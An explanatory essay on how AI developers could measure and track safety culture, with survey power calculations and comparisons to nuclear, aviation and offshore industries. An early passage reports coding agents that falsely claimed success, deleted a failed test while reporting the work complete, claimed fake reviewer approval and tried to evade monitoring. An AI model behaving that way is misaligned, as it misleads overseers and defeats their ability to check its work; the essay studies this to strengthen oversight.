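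People can misjudge even their own work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its latest model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Staff are unlikely to be better at judging the quality of work they have only skimmed.

Records written by agents can be wrong too. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from the organisation's own work. In around 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and a similar share included serious attempts to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had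 approved their work.

The rates may differ inside Anthropic and OpenAI, since these sessions did not come from either company. If the 2% rate applied there, an engineer who supervised 50 sessions a week would receive about one seriously misleading report a week. For the table of traits, a record that shows every safety test as finished is weak evidence if an agent filled it in, so the assessor should take the test results from the system that ran the tests.

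Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they take effect. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, which people had missed. Most of the bugs would still have got through, and a reviewer built on the same model as the code's author may share its blind spots.

A staff survey can still measure how well people supervise AI agents. For example, it could include the statement "Last week I approved an AI-written change that I did not fully understand". If more people agreed each quarter, that would be an early sign that staff were losing track of the work. The company could check their answers against the time they spent on reviews. The survey could also ask how often people had stopped an agent or rejected its work, and whether the schedule left them time to do so.

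Before August, a staff survey could not have revealed the January break-in, even if employees were observant and unafraid to report problems, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. An assessor therefore needs logs of what the agents did as well as answers from the people who supervise them.

There are far too many logs for people to read. In Anthropic's widest search, an automated scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. People could check the process by reading a random sample of the transcripts the scan passed over. But if they read 1,000 and found nothing wrong, up to about 0.3% could still contain problems, which is more than a million transcripts. Sampling is a good way to measure common faults, such as exaggerated claims of success, but it cannot rule out a rare break-in.

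Outside investigators may be able to connect the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic says that, under an agreement to investigate the four break-ins, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore ask whether anyone had doubted that the test machines were offline and, if so, how that doubt was handled.

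Aviation will face a milder version of this problem. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, "digital colleagues" will assist pilots and air traffic controllers within about a decade. EUROCONTROL's questionnaire covers colleagues' commitment to safety, which makes little sense for software. A better question might be whether a controller feels free to overrule the software when traffic is heavy.

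### Culture is not a component to install

Adopting all six statements in the table would give a developer a questionnaire, but it would not create a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a part that a company can add to get a predictable reduction in risk. They cite Silbey's observation that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system to be installed. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry out those actions.

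Their example is a junior pilot who overrules a senior one. A good culture lets the junior pilot try, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that permission to raise any concern changes little if managers argue the matter afresh each time.

This suggests a more demanding record than any in the table. Before a safety test, a developer could write down which results would stop the release and who would have the authority to stop it. An assessor could later compare the record with what happened. If a model failed and the company then changed those criteria, the assessor would have strong evidence of production pressure, whatever staff had said about speaking up.

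Companies sometimes appoint an official critic to argue against a plan. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which this had little effect when the dissent was insincere or when others saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. An assessor should therefore count how often a critic's objection changed a plan, and give no credit merely for having a critic.

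Borrowed vocabulary can also mislead. After the first three break-ins, Anthropic said its response was "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" (a postmortem is a review of what went wrong), as quoted by CyberScoop. In context, the company meant that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner's setup error had contributed. That is a good attitude toward a supplier, but it does not establish which mistakes an engineer can report without punishment. The FAA's reporting programmes have written rules on this, and an assessor would want to see Anthropic's.

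Measurement can still be useful. Kroll and colleagues think some practices help, including team training that makes it easier to challenge superiors. Their warning applies mainly to a developer that runs a survey, publishes a good score and treats the matter as settled.

### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

Many writers have compared AI with nuclear technology, and many others have objected to the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also software, which is hard to detect and track, and private companies dominate its development. AI changes much faster, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

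Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ a good deal. It can supply concepts, encourage people to consider bold policies, and show why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, the missing count of shutdowns shows what AI developers would have to start recording before anyone could test a survey at their companies.

Most of the debate concerns weapons, treaties and rivalry between countries, which have little to do with staff surveys. Only one of Hatz's four groups of studies covers domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear power and aviation, and she describes that group as fairly new and quite optimistic. One of its main recommendations is that AI developers build a strong safety culture, but this doesn't show that the instruments for measuring safety culture would work there.

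Critics had objected that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and that none of these apply to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) responds that its comparison is with civilian nuclear power. This answers objections about arms races, but a power reactor also has clear physical limits and distinct failures, which partly explain why a plant's safety record is easy to count.

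How well these instruments measure culture at an AI developer depends more on whether its staff behave like a nuclear plant's when a deadline conflicts with safety than on whether AI is as dangerous as a reactor. Managers at Texas City and NASA gave way to similar pressure, and nothing about AI seems likely to make its developers immune. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that older lessons about organisations still apply to AI, despite its novelty.

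The size of the relationship between survey scores and later harm varied widely across the settings in the studies that Beus and colleagues pooled. So a developer can reasonably borrow the nuclear industry's questions, but not its correlations or average scores.

### Has anyone validated a questionnaire for AI companies?

No published safety climate questionnaire appears to have been validated at the companies that train the most capable models. The nearest candidate is the questionnaire in *Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026), which covers how leaders behave in workplaces that use AI. It has three questions on each of 36 kinds of behaviour. Two of these behaviours are close to safety culture: making it safe to disagree with an AI system's output, and enforcing ethical limits when doing so requires a sacrifice.

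Akben and Coyne developed the questions with data on 589 leaders and tested them on another 601. The tests covered whether the questions grouped as planned and whether they added anything to existing measures. But they compared the answers with outcomes measured at the same time, so the results do not show that the scores predict later outcomes. The study also was not about safety at AI developers. A developer could borrow the questions about disagreement and costly limits, and should put them to the people who work under its leaders.

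Even a well-tested questionnaire can fail in a new workplace. *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026) adapted two validated questionnaires for a global organisation that supports safety-critical industries, and invited all 21,148 employees and contractors to respond. Cronbach's alpha for the six questions on safe use of email was only 0.41, far below the 0.77 to 0.96 for the factors in the nuclear survey. An alpha of 0.41 implies an average correlation of about 0.10 between the six questions, so they hardly measured the same thing. An AI developer that adapted the nuclear survey would have to repeat the factor analysis and reliability checks with its own staff before relying on the scores.

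## Could repeated measurement detect drift in time?

An AI developer with a tested questionnaire could ask its staff the same questions every year and watch for a fall in the average score. Its chance of detecting a fall would depend on the size of the fall, how many people answered and how much their answers varied. No AI developer appears to have published data on that variation, so the calculations here use the standard deviation of 0.79 that Morrow and colleagues found among individual nuclear workers on a seven-point scale. If answers vary more among staff at AI developers, the chance of detecting a fall would be lower than these calculations suggest.

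### How small a fall could a survey detect?

Two surveys of an unchanged company will give slightly different averages because different people answer. With *n* randomly chosen people in each round, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a difference due to chance) is 0.79 × √(2/*n*). With 200 people per round, it is 0.079.

Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. But if the true fall were exactly that size, about half of all surveys would show a smaller one and miss it. For an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power, the true fall has to be another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total:

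smallest detectable fall = 2.8 × 0.79 × √(2/200) ≈ 0.22

For comparison, the scores of American plants in the nuclear survey had a standard deviation of about 0.19, after removing chance differences in who answered. If a developer's score fell from the equivalent of an average plant's to that of a clearly below-average one, a survey of 200 people would therefore miss the change about a third of the time.

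| Who answers in each round | Smallest fall with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a fall of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 different people | 0.57 | 15% |
| 200 different people | 0.22 | 67% |
| The same 200 people twice | 0.14 | 97% |
| 1,000 different people | 0.10 | Over 99% |

Asking the same people twice helps because habitual optimists and pessimists are in both rounds. The table assumes each person's two scores correlate at 0.6. Individual changes then have a standard deviation of 0.79 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.71. The standard error of the average change for 200 people is only 0.05.

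These formulas assume a random sample from a much larger workforce. If all 30 members of a safety team answer both times, there is no sampling error, so the 0.57 in the table does not apply, and a measured fall of 0.2 is the actual change in the team's average. The analyst still has to judge whether the change will last, since one person who drops from 6 to 3 after a bad week lowers the average by 0.1. If such fluctuations are why the correlation is only 0.6, the team's average would move by more than 0.25 about one time in 20 without any lasting change. A survey of 200 out of 400 people is between these two cases and could detect a fall of about 0.16.

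Gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden drop. If the score falls by 0.05 every quarter, samples of 200 will rarely show a significant change from one quarter to the next, and a manager who only compares each survey with the previous one may never see a reason for concern. A line fitted through five quarterly surveys would have about an 80% chance of detecting the decline, but by then a year would have passed and the score would have fallen by 0.2.

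### Nine companies are too few to validate a score

Detecting a fall in scores is useful only if lower scores go with worse safety. The nuclear researchers tested this by comparing 63 sites, but the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine AI developers. With nine companies, a correlation between survey scores and later incidents must exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant.

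Correlations in other industries are much weaker than that. If the true figure for AI developers were −0.30, a study of all nine would have only about a 12% chance of a significant result, and any significant result would make the correlation look more than twice as strong as it is. If the study found a correlation of −0.30, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.80 to 0.45. Researchers would need about 85 organisations for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.30, and far fewer companies than that train the most capable models.

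Ten years of data on nine companies would give 90 pairs of scores and outcomes, but much less information than data on 90 separate companies. A company's results are similar from year to year, and a new law or a price war would affect all nine companies at once.

A large developer could instead compare 85 of its own teams to see whether those with low scores later skipped more tests. This would be useful, but the teams share a chief executive and a release schedule, so it could not show what a low score means for the company as a whole. Results for work groups can also show delays that are hard to explain. Bergman and colleagues report that in Neal and Griffin's five-year study of groups at one organisation, safety climate in the second year was related to accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth.

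Offshore researchers have faced the same shortage of sites. Mearns, Whitaker and Flin (2001), in *Benchmarking Safety Climate in Hazardous Environments*, surveyed nine North Sea installations in consecutive years, examining absolute changes in safety climate as well as differences between installations. For an AI developer, too, comparing itself with its own past is more practical than comparing itself with other developers.

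### What long-running surveys have detected

Norway has surveyed its oil and gas workers every two years since about 2000. It invites all of them rather than a sample, according to the Norwegian government's *Risk, development and follow-up*. Mathisen, Tjora and colleagues (2023), in *The differential impact of organizational restructuring and downsizing*, analysed 62,535 responses from seven rounds between 2007 and 2019. The safety climate score came from nine statements, including one that in practice production takes priority over health and safety.

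Between September 2014 and January 2016, the oil price fell from about $100 to $30 a barrel. Companies cut jobs, merged departments and paid less attention to maintenance. The survey detected the effect. The published results, averaged across all groups of workers, give a score of 4.07 out of 5 in 2013, 4.03 in 2015, 3.88 in 2017 and 4.01 in 2019.

The fall from 2015 to 2017 was less than a quarter of the standard deviation of individual answers, even though it followed some of the most drastic cuts in the industry's history. It was clear only because more than 7,000 people answered each time. A survey of 200 people would have had slightly less than a two-in-three chance of detecting it. The fall also appeared at least two years after the cuts began.

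Breaking results down by group can also hide an overall decline. In 2015 the overall average was slightly lower than in 2013, but it had risen in all four groups that Mathisen and colleagues compared: workers who had experienced job cuts, reorganisation, both or neither. The share who had experienced both rose from 17% to 60%, and that group always had the least favourable results. Many of the people who joined it were probably more content than those already in it, so they raised its average even as the workforce as a whole became less favourable.

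Trends are also easier to see across an industry than on one platform. In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) checked whether earlier surveys could have warned of three serious close calls on Norwegian installations. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year before its incident. The changes over time were so small that the researchers doubted managers would have acted on them.

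The closest parallel to a single AI developer may be the NRC, whose inspector general has surveyed the agency's staff repeatedly since 1998. The seventh survey, in February 2020, went to all 2,802 employees, and 76% replied. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) reports that scores had fallen since 2015 in all 12 comparable categories, nine of them significantly. Favourable answers dropped by 10 percentage points for management and by 18 for hiring, developing and keeping staff. With so many replies, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about three points on a single question.

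The survey also showed that the dissatisfaction was mainly with senior management, because ratings of immediate supervisors changed much less. But it could not show whether the NRC was becoming a weaker regulator. In focus groups, staff worried that new guidance on risk and fewer inspections would reduce the agency's focus on safety, while leaders said the changes made it more efficient without lowering standards. The scores could have fallen because of drift, or because staff disliked a sensible reform.

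### When the people who answer change

The NRC invited 3,670 people to take the survey in 2015 and 2,802 in 2020, so part of the change in its scores may be due to which people had left. In 2020, people with less than three years or more than 15 years at the agency answered more favourably than those with between four and 14 years.

By contrast, Gyekye (2006) reported in *Organisational tenure & safety perceptions* that long-serving workers rated the safety climate higher than newcomers did. A developer therefore cannot assume that hiring will move its score in a particular direction.

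Hiring can hide a fall in existing employees' scores. If the average among a company's 1,000 existing employees drops from 5.6 to 5.4, and it hires 500 enthusiastic people who average 6.0, the overall average is still 5.6. A larger sample would only estimate that misleading average more precisely.

Staff cuts also change the mix of respondents. In the Norwegian survey, the share who reported no more than two years in the industry fell from 13.4% in 2007 to 2.0% in 2017. At the NRC, more than 400 people left during 2025 and only 63 joined, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, and many who left were senior staff with more than a decade at the agency. Scores from before and after that year would come from noticeably different workforces.

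An analyst can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for people who were present in both rounds and people who joined later. Adjusting each round to the same mix of jobs and lengths of service also helps, but it cannot recover the views of people who have left.

### When standards slip along with practice

A steady score does not rule out drift, because staff who have got used to less testing, as NASA's engineers got used to O-ring damage, may keep giving the same answers. Norway's regulator, Havtil, reported that workers' views of safety were stable in the country's thirteenth offshore survey, in 2025, and that most changes were positive. A separate report on the industry also rated safety as stable and high, but NITO, an engineers' union that took part in the work, says it identified several worrying developments, particularly from the employees' point of view. The survey average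 alone cannot show whether those worries are exaggerated or whether other workers have got used to the same conditions.

Questions about events are less vulnerable to changing standards than questions about adequacy. "Did your last release go out with planned tests unfinished?" means the same thing every year, whereas the answer to "Do we test enough?" depends on what the person now thinks is enough. A developer could also survey new recruits in their first month, before they absorb the company's habits, and compare their answers with those of earlier recruits. This works less well if the recruits come from rival developers whose standards have slipped too.

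### When the results arrive too late

More than four years passed between the NRC's 2015 and 2020 surveys, so nobody can tell from the scores when the decline began. The 2020 survey closed on 28 February, and its report is dated five months later, on 29 July. An AI developer that releases a model every few months could release one or two in that time.

A 2025 law reduced safety culture assessments of California's electricity companies from every year to every two years, according to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Safety Culture Assessment Reports for California's Electrical Corporations*. The office wants to follow each company's culture over time, but over six years it will now have three assessments per company instead of six.

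Bergman's team would prefer monthly surveys, according to Safety+Health. But a company of 1,000 people that surveyed a different twelfth of its staff each month would get at most about 83 responses a month. With that many, it could reliably detect a fall from one month to the next only if the fall was about 0.34 or larger. If it surveyed more people each month, survey fatigue would probably reduce the response rate.

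Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a company checks for a significant fall every quarter for three years, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one even if nothing has changed. It could respond to a first low result by repeating the survey or holding interviews, and save stronger action for a fall that persists.

### Panels, scenarios, leavers and records

Four other designs deal with some of these problems, and none deals with all of them.

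| Design | Changing staff | Slipping standards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: the same people answer each time | Separates changed opinions from changed staff, but misses newcomers | Little help | Depends on how often they answer |
| Fixed scenarios: staff judge the same invented case each time | Little help | Can show that people now accept what they once rejected | Depends on how often they answer |
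| Leavers' interviews | Recover some views that the next survey would miss | Help if people left because standards were falling | Evidence arrives all year |
| Records with limits set in advance | Do not depend on who answers a survey | Help as long as nobody moves the limit | Available at every release |

A panel is the most precise kind of survey, but it loses members. If 15% leave each year, a panel of 200 shrinks to about 123 after three years, and the smallest detectable fall grows from 0.14 to 0.18. The people who stay may also be more contented than those who leave. A company can add some new staff to the panel every year. It still has to link each person's answers over time, which requires more trust than an anonymous survey.

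The wording of the questions also has to stay the same in every round. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes a panel at a state transport department, where employees answered 16 questions before they received the AI assistant Copilot and again in the eighth week. The first round asked about their expectations and the second about their experience. This made sense for a study of a new tool, but a difference between the rounds could partly reflect the change in wording.

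A developer might give staff the same scenario each year, in which a model has passed six of eight safety tests, the last two need four more days, and the launch is due in two days. Staff would say whether their team would delay the launch. If 30% expected it to go ahead one year and 45% the next, the company would have good evidence that its norms had changed, since 200 new respondents per round are enough to detect a change of about 14 percentage points. But people may learn which answer the company wants, and a scenario about today's tests may make little sense in two years.

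Employees who leave can speak more freely because their manager no longer controls their next appraisal, although they may still hold shares or need a reference. They are not typical employees, so their answers are best compared with those of the previous year's leavers. An outsider should ask every leaver the same questions, including whether they saw a safety rule relaxed and whether they told anyone.

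Records can reveal a trend without a survey. From 2010 to 2013, the NRC saw a rising number of concerns about whether people felt free to speak up at Shaw Modular Services, a supplier to the nuclear industry. It inspected the company three times between January 2011 and September 2012 and found that attempts to correct problems had been ineffective. Vinnem's *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* describes how Norway's offshore programme combines its survey with data on the warning signs of major accidents and on the equipment meant to prevent them.

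Chance also makes drift hard to detect in counts. If a developer normally grants about four exceptions to its release rules each quarter, it might set an alarm at nine or more, which would happen by chance in only about 2% of quarters. If the true rate doubled to eight, the alarm would go off in only about 41% of quarters, and there would be a 35% chance of no alarm for half a year. For the most serious departures, such as launching a model that has failed a required safety test, a single case should be enough to trigger an outside review.

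The company also has to decide how to set the limit. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog, reports that Norway's serious injury rate rose in 2023 but stayed within the range expected from the previous ten years. Such a range works well for identifying an unusual year. But if a developer recalculated its limit every year from recent exceptions, the limit would drift along with practice, like ONR's benchmark. The developer would do better to fix the limit at the start and let someone outside the release team decide whether to change it.
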